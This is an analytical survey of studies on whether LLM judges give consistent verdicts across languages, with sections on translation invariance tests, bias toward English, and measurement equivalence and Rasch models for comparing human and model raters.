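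The rubric can't fully explain the lower Japanese scores, however. Llama's replies scored lower in Japanese by about 1.4 points or more, and GPT-4.1 nano's by 0.1 to 0.5. If the rubric simply penalised Japanese habits of comforting, both models' scores should have fallen by similar amounts. Llama's replies probably were worse in Japanese. For GPT-4.1 nano, the gap nearly disappeared when the prompt included examples. The examples may have improved its Japanese replies, or they may have led it to name feelings in the way the rubric rewarded.

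The two sets of conversations also differed. Part of the Japanese material came from a separate Japanese collection with shorter dialogues, and GPT-4.1 mini had translated another part from English. Because the judge was scoring replies to different messages, even a perfect judge could have produced different averages.

Human ratings could have settled some of this, but the published averages combine English and Japanese, and the raters agreed only modestly (alpha 0.39). People and the judge also favoured different models on at least one quality. When both models were shown examples, the judge scored GPT-4.1 nano higher than Llama for respectful, non-judgemental language (6.90 against 6.65), while people scored Llama slightly higher for non-judgemental tone (5.98 against 5.85). The difference in the human scores is small, but the disagreement is a reason to check the judge before trusting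 it on smaller gaps between languages.

A direct check would use sets of three Japanese replies to the same message: one that names the person's feeling, one that implies it, and one that ignores it. Native speakers would rate how well each reply responds to the person, and the judge would score the replies under the original rubric and under one that accepts implied acknowledgement. The original rubric would be partly responsible for the low Japanese scores if native speakers rated the implied reply close to the explicit one, but the judge scored it close to the one that ignores the feeling. If native speakers also preferred the explicit reply, the rubric could stay as it is.

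## Testing whether the verdict changes with the language

Researchers test language invariance by giving a judge the same material in two languages and counting how often the verdict changes. Pang and colleagues' comparison of English and Japanese was not a test of this kind. In a test from June 2026, four judges changed 11% to 14% of their verdicts when English items appeared in Chinese.

### How the test works

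The instructions, the rubric and the material to be judged can each be in a different language. If researchers translate all three at once, they can't tell which one caused a change in the verdict. It is better to start with a run entirely in English and translate one part at a time.

| Instructions | Rubric | Message and reply | What a changed verdict points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | English (repeated) | Random variation |
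| Mandarin | English | English | Language of the instructions |
| English | Mandarin | English | Language of the rubric |
| English | English | Mandarin | Language of the material |

The repeated run matters because a model can answer an identical prompt differently, even at temperature 0, which is meant to minimise randomness. Suppose a judge changes 5% of its verdicts when it sees the English prompt again and 13% when the material is in Mandarin. Roughly 8 of those 13 percentage points then come from the language. The Mandarin run needs repeating too, since the judge may be less consistent in Mandarin.

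Researchers should count how many individual verdicts change as well as compare average scores, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. They also need some items with known answers, because when the right verdict is the same in both languages, a change shows that the judge was wrong in one language but not which one.

### Five judges and 25 languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, a model built for multilingual use, as judges. They used five collections of parallel texts covering 25 languages in total: reading questions, maths problems, translations, summaries and everyday dialogues. The instructions stayed in English. Each judge marked answers as correct or incorrect, and in a separate run graded them from 1 to 5.

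To measure consistency, Fu and Liu treated a judge's verdicts in each language as if they came from a different rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa. They report an average of about 0.3, but their detailed results average 0.24 for the yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for the grades.

Most verdicts can stay the same across languages even when kappa is this low. Because parallel wrong answers are hard to find, Fu and Liu had the judges assess only reference answers, which are supposed to be correct. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers to the reading questions. Together with its kappa of 0.14 on those questions, this implies that it gave the same verdict in any two languages about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54 on summaries, but the same calculation gives only 79% agreement between languages.

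Kappa was low for GPT-3.5 because the few answers it rejected differed from language to language. The inconsistency is real but minor, since GPT-3.5 was nearly always right. The study can't show whether a judge would catch the same bad answer in both English and Mandarin, which is what most users need to know.

Verdicts in European languages generally agreed with the English ones more than verdicts in languages with little training data did. On the maths problems, one judge's verdicts in Telugu agreed with its English ones about as often as chance would predict (a kappa of 0.002). Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its consistency, from 0.25 to 0.32 on the reading questions.

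Larger models were not reliably more consistent. On translations, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 beat the 72-billion-parameter version. Fu and Liu also conclude that multilingual training doesn't directly help, because Aya showed no noticeable advantage. This evidence is weak, since the models differ in much more than their training languages. Aya's average yes/no kappa is 0.27, which equals the average for Qwen, a model more than twice its size, and is well above Llama's 0.16.

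Fu and Liu recommend a majority vote among the three open models, Llama, Qwen and Aya. They compare the vote with the worst of the three, and it was usually more consistent. It was more consistent than the best of the three in only 2 of 10 cases. Voting is therefore sensible when it's unclear which judge to trust, but testing the judges and picking the best one would usually have worked better. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

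### English, Chinese and a mixture of both

Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, used newer judges and included wrong answers. The test, Judge-LS, starts from 419 English items, each with an instruction and two answers, one of which follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 Mini translated each item into Chinese and into Chinese with some terms left in English. Yin instructed it to preserve every error. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders and chose the better one or declared a tie.

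The accuracy figures below count ties as wrong.

| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Accuracy in mixture | Verdicts changed, English to Chinese | Verdicts changed, English to mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 77.9% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5% | 74.0% | 73.9% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.5% | 83.3% | 82.3% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
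| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 11.1% | 10.7% |

Every judge was most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 Mini lost 6 points in Chinese, but this understates how much changed. About 10% of its verdicts went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. Even on the 100 ordinary items, where the judges averaged 93% in English, 13% of verdicts changed in Chinese. (The other 319 items have wrong answers designed to look good.)

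For comparison, swapping the order of the two answers changed an average of 12.1% of the English verdicts, so translating an item into Chinese changed these judges' verdicts about as often as swapping its answers. In the mixed version, swapping changed 18.1% of verdicts on average and 22.2% for Gemini. Many Chinese speakers write about technical subjects in this mixture, so the mixed version is worth testing separately.

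Yin made one call per condition at temperature 0, so some of the changed verdicts may be random variation. Randomness alone is unlikely to explain why all four judges did worse in Chinese, but bad translations might. If GPT-4.1 Mini corrected an error in the weaker answer while translating it, the pair would have been harder for every judge to tell apart. An automatic check flagged 19 suspicious items, and excluding them lowered the rates only slightly, to between 9.1% and 13.8%. The check covered missing text and altered numbers but not changes in meaning, and no bilingual person reviewed the full set.

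### Whether judges prefer English answers

A model can judge worse in Chinese without preferring English answers, so Yin tested for a preference by pairing the better English answer from each item with its own Chinese translation. The right verdict was a tie, and the judges gave it in 82% to 98% of cases. When they chose a version, all four picked the Chinese one more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the clearest preference, choosing Chinese in 15.0% of cases and English in 2.6%.

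Zhou, Luo and colleagues reported in *Fairness or Fluency?* (January 2026) that most judges favour English answers. They tested seven judges, most of them open models, on 11,478 multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages. The judge had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and the other in a different language.

They measured preference by comparing accuracy. If a judge was right 85% of the time when the correct answer was in English and 75% when it was in Chinese, that would count as a 10-point preference for English. Most judges favoured English when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, the results varied. Aya Expanse still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus, a multilingual judge model, almost always favoured the other language.

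The two studies are compatible because they tested the judges under different conditions. Yin's judges saw two versions of the same good answer and could declare a tie. Zhou and colleagues allowed no ties, so a judge that couldn't identify the correct answer had to choose on some other basis, and familiarity with the language is an obvious candidate. Their study also included Yoruba and Swahili, in which some judges did little better than guessing even when both answers were in the same language, so a judge that handles Yoruba poorly will probably choose an English answer over a Yoruba one.

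The studies also had no judge in common, so nobody knows which of these differences matters most. Running Yin's four judges on the Chinese part of the January test, with and without ties, would help to find out. Until then, developers can avoid the problem by never comparing replies in different languages.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether these judges simply favour text that is more predictable to them, as English usually is. They found only a weak link between predictability and preference (correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and how unpredictable the answer was). After they allowed for predictability, the language of the answers still helped to explain the judges' choices, especially for Yoruba.

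### Translation compared with rewording

Translation also changes a text's tone and sentence structure, so rewording the English alone might have changed some verdicts. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested both translation and rewording in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. Six judges assessed a model's replies to requests such as estimating a credit score. Google Translate put the replies into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and GPT-4o Mini wrote ten English variations of each reply, some more formal, casual or cautious.

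One criterion was whether the reply explained its decision. Depending on the judge, verdicts on this matched in 82% to 99% of comparisons between languages, but in 64% to 78% of comparisons between English variations. Rewording changed the verdicts more often than translation did. Some of the changes between English variations were probably justified, because the variations included shortened replies that might have lost part of the explanation. Still, researchers who test only translations could attribute changes to the language when any rewording would have caused them.

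The judges were also generally more consistent on visible features, such as warnings, than on cultural sensitivity. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations in English and Hindi and found that it sometimes interpreted "cultural sensitivity" as mentioning local details and sometimes as avoiding stereotypes. "Tactful" is at least as vague, so a judge could easily interpret it differently in each language unless the rubric defines it.

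### Customer-support conversations in three related languages

*Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (Chung and Freienthal, 2026) comes closest to testing how models judge conversational quality. It covers Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. Chung and Freienthal, who work at the customer-service software company Zendesk, had six models write customer-support conversations in each language from the same specifications, such as the industry, the customer's problem and the number of messages. GPT-5 Mini then scored 100 conversations from each model in each language.

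They report that the judge ranked the six models similarly in all three languages for grammar, readability and fluency, but not for coherence, which is whether a conversation makes sense as a whole. Their measure was Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The six models' rankings for coherence, compared across 15 pairs of models, had a tau of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian, which would mean that the rankings were unrelated. Chung and Freienthal conclude that judgements of coherence don't carry over between languages.

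The average scores in the same paper contradict this.

| Writer | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command-R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

The models rank in almost the same order in every column. Only neighbouring models with nearly equal scores change places, and tau calculated from these averages is 0.8 or higher for each pair of languages. These averages conflict with the claim that coherence rankings break down, which should not be repeated until someone explains the discrepancy. The rankings did change substantially on another measure, how well the judge could work out a conversation's original specifications, but that does not measure the conversation's quality.

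Even a real change in ranking would have been hard to interpret. The models wrote new conversations in each language instead of translating the same ones, so a model could have ranked lower in Estonian because it writes worse Estonian. Chung and Freienthal acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out.

In a more useful check, a native speaker translated the judge's instructions into Estonian, and the average scores moved by less than 0.05. The language of the instructions apparently mattered little for this judge, although individual scores could have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out.

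Three native speakers of Estonian also read 100 of the conversations. They mostly found the conversations logical but too formal, and some phrases sounded translated from English. One support agent introduced himself with "Harald siin", a literal translation of "Harald here". An Estonian would more likely say "Mina olen Harald" ("I am Harald"). Readers notice such faults in tone at once, but the study didn't test whether the judge detected them, and politeness was not among its criteria.

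### When the standard itself may shift

A judge can also apply a different standard in each language. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Xu and Hu had GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B look for stigma against mental illness in English conversations about a fictional person, Avery, and in Chinese translations of those conversations. They ran every item 30 times in each language and used the most common verdict, which greatly reduces the effect of random variation.

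Both models missed more of the stigmatising conversations in Chinese than in English. The share missed rose from 53% to 57% for GPT-4o and from 45% to 56% for Qwen3. In both languages, about 93% of the conversations they flagged were in fact stigmatising. The models flagged fewer conversations in Chinese, as if the threshold for calling something stigmatising were higher.

Both models also gave more stigmatising answers in Chinese on most of the questionnaires they answered about attitudes to mental illness. On a five-point scale of shame about seeking help, GPT-4o averaged 2.33 in English and 2.86 in Chinese. Both models also tended to rate depression in social media posts as milder in Chinese. GPT-4o underestimated its severity in 43 posts only in Chinese and in 11 only in English.

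Xu and Hu suggest that the models may have learned different social attitudes with each language, and they cite research that finds more stigma around mental illness in Chinese and other East Asian settings. This is plausible, but so are more ordinary explanations. The models may be slightly worse at reading Chinese, or the translations may have softened some remarks, though a different translation method gave broadly similar results. The study also can't separate the effect of the instructions' language from that of the conversations' language, because the two changed together.

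The correct labels came from the English originals, and no Chinese readers labelled the translations. If Chinese readers would object to the same remarks, the models are making more mistakes in Chinese. But if they would find some of those remarks acceptable, the models may match Chinese readers' judgments more closely than the figures indicate. Even then, a mental health service might want the stricter standard in both languages, for the same reason that a university shouldn't adopt native speakers' prejudice against learners.

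### Agreement and accuracy moving apart

*When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, June 2026) describes a method meant to improve judges by making their verdicts agree across languages. The judge translates an item into several languages and assesses each version separately. If the verdicts disagree too much, the judge reads all the verdicts and its reasons for them, then judges again.

This helped when limited to three rounds. On questions about cause and effect, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 63.4% for the small Qwen 2.5 7B and from 82.8% to 85.4% for GPT-4.1. Consistency rose too. But when Fu and Lu ran the Qwen judge for more than three rounds, its verdicts became even more consistent but less accurate, because it was settling some disagreements on the wrong answer.

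Choosing between judges by their consistency could be an even worse mistake. Before any of these rounds, Qwen had a kappa of 0.40 on the same questions and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had 0.18. But Claude was right 85% of the time and Qwen 59%, on a test where guessing would score 50%.

(The 0.18 can't be an ordinary kappa for yes/no verdicts. About half the test answers were wrong by design, and a judge that was right 85% of the time on such a set would have to agree with itself across languages at more than 0.3. The figure may instead measure whether the judge was right about the same items in each language.)

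Simple voting across languages gave mixed results. It raised the Qwen judge's accuracy by about a percentage point on four of the six tests, but lowered it from 59% to 49% on the cause-and-effect questions and from 67% to 50%, no better than guessing, on a test of what pronouns refer to. Fu and Lu attribute such failures to noisy verdicts. Noise could explain the first drop, because the languages included Quechua and Haitian Creole. It seems a less likely explanation for the second, because the pronoun test used only English, German, French and Russian. That drop is strange enough that someone should check how the votes were combined before giving up on voting.

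One example shows how a poor translation can cause a disagreement. The English sentence is "The secretary put the caller on hold", and the judge had to decide whether the caller then waited on the line. The Chinese version used 搁置 (*gēzhì*), which means to shelve something, such as a plan. The judge answered no in Chinese and yes in Turkish. After reading the Turkish verdict, it switched to yes in Chinese. That answer was correct, but the judge's explanation was that the secretary had ignored the caller, which is not what the English sentence means.

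### When a judge of tact should change its verdict

The right answer in that example was the same in every language, but an accurate translation can change the right answer to a question about tact. In this constructed case, a client asks a supplier to move a delivery forward to Friday, and the supplier refuses. The scores, from 1 to 5, are what a careful reader might give for tact.

| Version | Text | Tact |
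|---|---|---|
| English original | I'm afraid that won't be possible. | 4 |
| Literal Mandarin | 恐怕那是不可能的。 ("I'm afraid that is impossible.") | 2 |
| Adapted Mandarin | 不好意思，周五恐怕有点困难。 ("Sorry, I'm afraid Friday is a bit difficult.") | 4 |

The English sentence is a standard polite refusal. The literal version keeps its meaning, but *bù kěnéng* ("impossible") sounds flat and final to a client. The adapted version apologises and calls the request difficult, which many Mandarin speakers would understand as a courteous no. An English-speaking client who read a literal translation of it might think Friday was still negotiable.

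Invariance is a fair requirement only for pairs that are equally tactful in both languages. The literal Mandarin translation is blunter than the English original, so a judge that correctly lowered its score from 4 to 2 would fail the invariance test, while one that missed the bluntness and gave both versions a 4 would pass.

Bilingual raters can find these pairs before anyone runs the judge. At least three people who regularly use both languages in the relevant setting should see the situation and both versions. Half should read the English first and half the Mandarin. They should then judge separately whether the versions commit the writer to the same thing and whether the recipient would find one of them ruder. They should not see the judge's verdicts, or they may explain away its mistakes as differences between the languages.

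Translating the Mandarin back into English is a common check, but it can miss the problem because a good translator could turn the blunt sentence into something very close to the original refusal. Bilingual raters can miss problems too, because people who work in both languages may have grown used to phrases that sound foreign to others. It helps to have a few people who mainly use Mandarin read the Mandarin version without the English and say whether anything sounds rude or translated.

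Pairs that the raters consider equally tactful go into the invariance test. Those where they agree that the tact has changed form a second test, in which the judge should change its verdict in the direction they gave. Pairs they can't agree on belong in neither. Suppose the raters find 150 equally tactful pairs and 30 in which the tact has changed, and two judges produce these results:

| | Verdicts changed, equally tactful pairs | Verdicts changed, pairs with changed tact | Verdicts changed overall |
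|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 6 of 150 | 18 of 30 | 24 of 180 (13%) |
| Judge B | 24 of 150 | 0 of 30 | 24 of 180 (13%) |

An ordinary invariance test would rate the two judges as equally consistent. But if judge A's 18 changes went in the direction the raters gave, its verdicts reflected most of the differences in tact and rarely changed because of the language alone. All of judge B's changes were in cases where the verdict should have stayed the same.

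## Testing whether scores mean the same in two cultures

Suppose a company's judge gives its chatbot an average of 4.1 out of 5 for empathy in English and 3.7 in Mandarin. The chatbot wrote different replies to different customers in each language, so there are no matched pairs to compare. We can conclude from these scores that the Mandarin replies are less empathetic only if a 4 stands for the same amount of empathy in both languages. Psychologists call this condition measurement equivalence, and they face the same problem whenever they give a questionnaire in two countries.

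### Three kinds of bias

*Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment* (van de Vijver and Tanzer, 1997) defines scores as biased when a difference between them doesn't correspond to a difference in the quality they are meant to measure. Its example is a geography test that asks for the capital of Poland. Pupils in central Europe have an advantage over Australian pupils on that question, even if they know no more geography overall. Bias therefore depends on which groups are compared. A test can be biased between Germans and Japanese but not between Germans and Danes, so a rubric that works for English and German may still fail for English and Mandarin.

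Construct bias means that the quality being measured differs between cultures. Van de Vijver and Tanzer give the example of filial piety, or being a good son or daughter, which in Chinese societies includes being ready to support elderly parents financially. A questionnaire based on the Western idea would leave that out. An empathy rubric that covers only acknowledging feelings has the same fault if readers in one culture also expect practical help. Researchers can then compare only the part both cultures share, but they should say they compared acknowledgement, not empathy.

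Method bias comes from how researchers collect the scores. If crowdworkers rate the English replies and counselling students rate the Mandarin ones, the students may be stricter about everything. Method bias often shifts all the scores in one group by a similar amount, so it's easy to mistake for a real difference.

Item bias affects a single question or criterion. English anxiety questionnaires often ask about "butterflies in the stomach", but in Dutch the phrase usually describes falling in love. In an empathy rubric, the criterion "uses the reader's first name" might reward warmth in English but penalise an equally warm Mandarin message that addresses a senior colleague by surname and title.

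### How people and models use a scale

*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) describes a standard account of how people answer survey questions, in which they understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgement and then choose a point on the scale. Two raters who judge a condolence the same way can still choose different numbers. Habits in choosing numbers are called response styles.

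Van de Vijver and Tanzer describe a study in which Hispanic respondents chose the ends of a five-point scale more often than White Americans did, but not the ends of a ten-point scale. Because the difference disappeared when the scale changed, it is unlikely to have been a difference in opinion. A panel that avoids the ends of a scale narrows the gaps between its scores. It might give 2 and 4 to two replies that another panel would give 1 and 5, even though both panels average 3. A generous panel instead adds roughly the same amount to every score.

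Language models' scores also vary with the language. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found that models rated political figures more positively on average in Arabic and Chinese than in other languages. It suggests, as one possible explanation, that the models reproduce East Asian survey respondents' greater tendency to give socially desirable answers. But the models may instead have learned from texts that were more favourable to those figures.

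Zhou and colleagues compared identical content in 23 languages, which gives better evidence of a shift in scoring. Average scores differed significantly between languages for every judge and reward model they tested, though some translations may have been worse than others.

Describing the behaviour that earns each score may reduce such differences among human raters. "Mentions the loss and offers specific help" leaves less room for interpretation than "good". The 2026 paper on self-rating bias cites survey research in which behavioural descriptions produced more consistent and valid answers than abstract labels.

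### Translating the rubric

In back-translation, a second translator puts the Mandarin rubric back into English without seeing the original. This catches omissions and obvious mistakes, but it can miss subtler changes in a rubric or a refusal that has become too blunt. For example, one English test asked where "a bird with webbed feet" was most likely to live. The Swedish version said "swimming feet", which gives away the answer. A competent translator would probably have turned that back into "webbed feet".

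In a Mandarin rubric, the question "Is the reply polite?" could use either 礼貌 (*lǐmào*) or 客气 (*kèqi*), and back-translation would turn both into "polite". But *kèqi* also suggests standing on ceremony, and Chinese friends often tell each other not to be so *kèqi*. Raters who score messages between close friends on how *kèqi* they are might give the highest score to the one that sounds most distant.

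Xu and Hu used back-translation to check the questionnaires on which GPT-4o showed more stigma in Chinese than in English. Some of that difference could arise because the Chinese wording is easier for anyone to agree with. Comparing average scores, as Xu and Hu did, means assuming that none of it does.

Van de Vijver and Tanzer recommend that a committee with linguistic, cultural and psychological expertise prepare the translation. Cognitive interviews can then show how raters understand it. In these, a rater reads a criterion, explains it in their own words, scores a reply while thinking aloud, and says why they chose a 3 rather than a 4. A few such interviews would probably reveal the problem with *kèqi*. Asking the judge to explain its scores is a weaker check, because the judges of learners' Japanese emails rarely mentioned the competence they had marked the writers down for.

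The International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) contains 18 recommendations. Five are about developing the translated test, and four are about confirming that it works. Researchers therefore need data from both populations even when the translation is good.

Better rubrics can also make scores harder to compare. A literal translation keeps every criterion, so its total scores may be directly comparable. If researchers replace some criteria to suit Mandarin, they can directly compare only scores on the criteria they kept, though some statistical models can link scores from partly different sets of criteria. Van de Vijver and Tanzer rule out numerical comparison if researchers write a new rubric. The two rubrics for the condolence to Ms Lin, for example, had only one criterion in common, so their totals can't be compared.

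### Structure, loadings and intercepts

The usual statistical model for such comparisons is

score = intercept + loading × quality + error

Quality here is the empathy of a reply, which nobody can observe directly. In psychology, it would be a trait of the person who answers, such as anxiety. Each criterion in the rubric has its own intercept and loading. The intercept is the score a reply of average quality would get, if researchers set that average at zero. The loading is how much the score rises with each unit of quality, and error covers everything else that affects the score.

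Suppose a criterion has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8 in English. A reply one unit better than average should score 3.8. If the intercept in Mandarin is 2.6 and the loading is the same, an equally good Mandarin reply should score 3.4. An improvement of one unit adds 0.8 in either language, but a Mandarin reply has to be better than an English one to get the same score.

| What is the same in both languages | What researchers may compare |
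|---|---|
| Structure (the same criteria measure the same quality) | Which criteria belong to the quality, but not the scores |
| Structure and loadings | Differences, such as whether an update improved the English replies more than the Mandarin ones |
| Structure, loadings and intercepts | Levels, such as whether the English replies are more empathic |

Van de Vijver and Tanzer liken scores with equal loadings but unequal intercepts to temperatures in Celsius and Kelvin. A rise of ten degrees is the same on both scales, but their zero points are 273 degrees apart. Anyone who knows that difference can convert between the scales, but researchers rarely know the equivalent difference between two languages. Ranking replies within one language requires only that the scores be valid in that language.

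To test for equivalence, researchers fit the model to both languages at once. They first let the loadings and intercepts differ, then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts as well, and check after each step whether the model fits clearly worse. The test requires scores on several criteria, because a single overall score contains too little information to estimate the loadings.

It isn't safe to assume that loadings are equal across languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested 102 language models on the same maths problems in 11 languages. When the problems were ranked by difficulty in each language, the rankings agreed at 0.53, where 1 means identical rankings. When they were ranked by how sharply they separated strong models from weak ones, which is what a loading measures, the rankings agreed at only 0.19. Rubric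 criteria may behave differently because maths problems have right answers, but that is no reason to assume that their loadings agree more closely across languages.

The equivalence test also cannot detect a serious form of bias, where a judge scores every criterion lower in one language by the same amount. Suppose the loadings are equal and a judge takes 0.4 points off every criterion in Mandarin. Less empathic replies would produce exactly the same scores, so the fitted model represents the shift as a difference in quality and the intercepts appear equal. The test can find a criterion that shifts more than the others, but detecting a uniform shift requires evidence from outside the judge's scores.

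### A judge with the same correlation in both languages

In this invented example, a judge's scores correlate at 0.7 with both an English panel's scores and a Mandarin panel's. On average, though, the judge scores 0.3 above the English panel and 0.3 below the Mandarin one. The table shows average empathy scores for two chatbots.

| | English panel | Judge in English | Mandarin panel | Judge in Mandarin |
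|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Chatbot B | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Chatbot A leads by 0.6 in every column because a constant offset doesn't affect rankings within a language. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.7 means the judge puts about 75% of pairs of English replies in the same order as the panel, with or without the extra 0.3.

The judge scores chatbot A as 0.4 points more empathic in English, but the panels score it as 0.2 points more empathic in Mandarin. The two offsets add up to 0.6, more than enough to reverse the result. A report that gave only the two correlations would not show this reversal.

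The gaps in the example could arise without any bias against Mandarin if the two panels use the scale differently. Suppose two replies, one in each language, are equally empathic, and the judge gives both 3.7. The English panel gives its reply 3.4 and the Mandarin panel gives its reply 4.0. The judge is again 0.3 above the English panel and 0.3 below the Mandarin panel, but it has treated the languages alike, and the Mandarin panel is 0.6 points more generous. If this explains the example, Chatbot A really is more empathic in English, and adjusting the judge to match each panel would introduce an error of 0.6 points into the comparison between languages.

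*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case with much larger offsets. Models wrote illustrated stories about living with diabetes in five African communities. A panel of people from each community scored about 40 stories about their own community from 0 to 100 for cultural fit, and five judges scored the same stories. GPT-5.5's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the panel's scores for both the Kikuyu of Kenya and Xichangana speakers in Mozambique. But GPT-5.5 scored the Kikuyu stories roughly 15 points below the Kikuyu panel, while all five judges scored the Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points above the Xichangana panel.

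With so few stories, each correlation could easily be off by 0.2, but no plausible error would explain offsets that far apart. The Xichangana panel's average was only 24.5. The panel made some specific criticisms, such as that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian, so the stories may well have been poor, but the panel may also have been strict. Since each panel rated only its own community's stories, we can't tell from the scores alone how much each explanation contributed to the low average.

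### Finding criteria that work differently

Differential item functioning means that a criterion gives different scores to equally good replies in two languages. Researchers can look for it with ordinal regression, which treats scores as ordered steps. For each step *k* on the scale,

log odds (score of at least *k*) = aₖ + b₁ × quality + b₂ × language + b₃ × quality × language

Language is coded as 0 for English and 1 for Mandarin. Researchers fit the equation with quality alone, then add language, then add the interaction between quality and language, and check whether each addition improves the fit.

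The coefficient b₂ works like a difference in intercepts. If b₂ is −0.7 for "uses the reader's first name" and b₃ is zero, a Mandarin reply's odds of reaching any given score are about half those of an equally empathic English reply. If the English reply has a 50% chance of scoring 4 or better, the Mandarin reply has a 33% chance. The coefficient b₃ works like a difference in loadings. If b₃ isn't zero, the gap between the languages changes with quality, so equally mediocre replies may score the same in both languages while equally good ones score differently.

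The difficulty is choosing a measure of quality for matching replies. Matching on the judge's total score would build any overall strictness about Mandarin into the matching, so the test would detect only criteria whose scores shift more or less than the rest. Matching on the panels' averages assumes that the panels are comparable. If the Mandarin panel is 0.6 points more generous, a Mandarin reply that averages 3.8 is worse than an English reply with the same average, and a fair judge that scores the Mandarin reply lower will look biased.

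Dhar and colleagues needed a similar comparison for their translated tests but could not assume that models were equally able in every language. They used as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. These anchors let them put English and each other language on a common scale, test the remaining questions, and trace the instability to particular ones. This method is sensible, but it would miss a translation effect that made every question harder without changing the ranking.

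Dropping every biased criterion can also leave too few to measure the trait. Van de Vijver and Tanzer report a comparison of American and Nigerian students in which 24 of an intelligence test's 46 questions had to be discarded because they were biased or didn't fit the statistical model. An empathy rubric with six criteria could easily shrink to two or three that no longer cover what people mean by empathy.

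### Ways to link two panels

Anchoring vignettes are short fixed cases that every rater scores along with the real material. Suppose both panels score the same description of a moderately empathic reply, and the English panel gives it 3.0 while the Mandarin panel gives it 3.6. That would suggest that the Mandarin panel is 0.6 points more generous and that the judge in the example was fair.

The method assumes that raters use the scale the same way for vignettes as for real replies, and that both panels see the same amount of empathy in each vignette. Translation could easily change how tactful a condolence is, which would violate the second assumption. A description of what the writer did ("mentions the death, offers to take over a project, says nothing personal") is easier to translate. But raters may be more forgiving of a description than of actual wording, which weakens the first assumption.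 Published tests of LLM judges do not seem to have used vignettes yet.

Researchers can also ask bilingual people to score replies in both languages. In the example, their scores would support the judge if they rated chatbot A's English replies 0.4 points above its Mandarin ones, and the panels if they rated the Mandarin replies 0.2 points higher. This assumes that bilingual raters apply the same standard in each language, but they may expect more formality when they read Mandarin. Van de Vijver and Tanzer also warn that bilingual people are often better educated than the general population and have had more contact with other cultures.

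The many-facet Rasch model combines all these ratings on one scale. It estimates how likely a rater is to give a score of *k* instead of the next lower score:

log (probability of *k* / probability of *k* − 1) = quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − step difficulty

Severity is how strict a rater is. If one rater's severity is 0.7 higher than another's, the stricter rater has half the odds of giving the same reply the higher of two adjacent scores. The model can compare raters who scored different replies if enough other raters connect them.

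The standard model assumes that every criterion separates good replies from bad ones equally well, that each rater's strictness stays constant, and that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) reviews versions that relax some of these assumptions.

If the English panel rates only English replies and the Mandarin panel only Mandarin ones, the data can't show whether low Mandarin scores come from strict raters or poor replies. Adding a judge that scores both sets doesn't solve this. The software will produce precise-looking estimates, but they assume that the judge is equally strict in both languages, which the study was supposed to test. Bilingual raters or shared vignettes have to link the two panels, and the analysis needs a separate severity for the judge in each language.

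### Rasch models applied to LLM judges

In *Rating the Raters* (2026), Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on a scale based on people's ratings of hate speech. The people and the models answered the same ten questions about social media comments. All nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median person did.

Sachdeva and Boudol then added a term that let each model's severity vary with the group a comment attacked. The variation was significant for 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group. All nine models called comments about Muslims hateful more readily than their overall severity predicted. Replacing the attacked group with the language of the text would test whether a judge is stricter in Mandarin, but their data are mostly English.

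They also found scales that didn't work despite good agreement. On the question about violence, the models' alpha was 0.758, but the steps between the five answers were out of order, so a higher answer didn't reliably mean a more violent comment. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate Rasch models to people's and LLMs' ratings of summaries and checks that both groups use all five scores. However, the two Rasch models have separate zero points, so a person's severity can't be compared directly with an LLM's.

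In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese essays, and eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English ones. The judges' scores for the Portuguese essays all had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with people's scores, but their averages differed by up to 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

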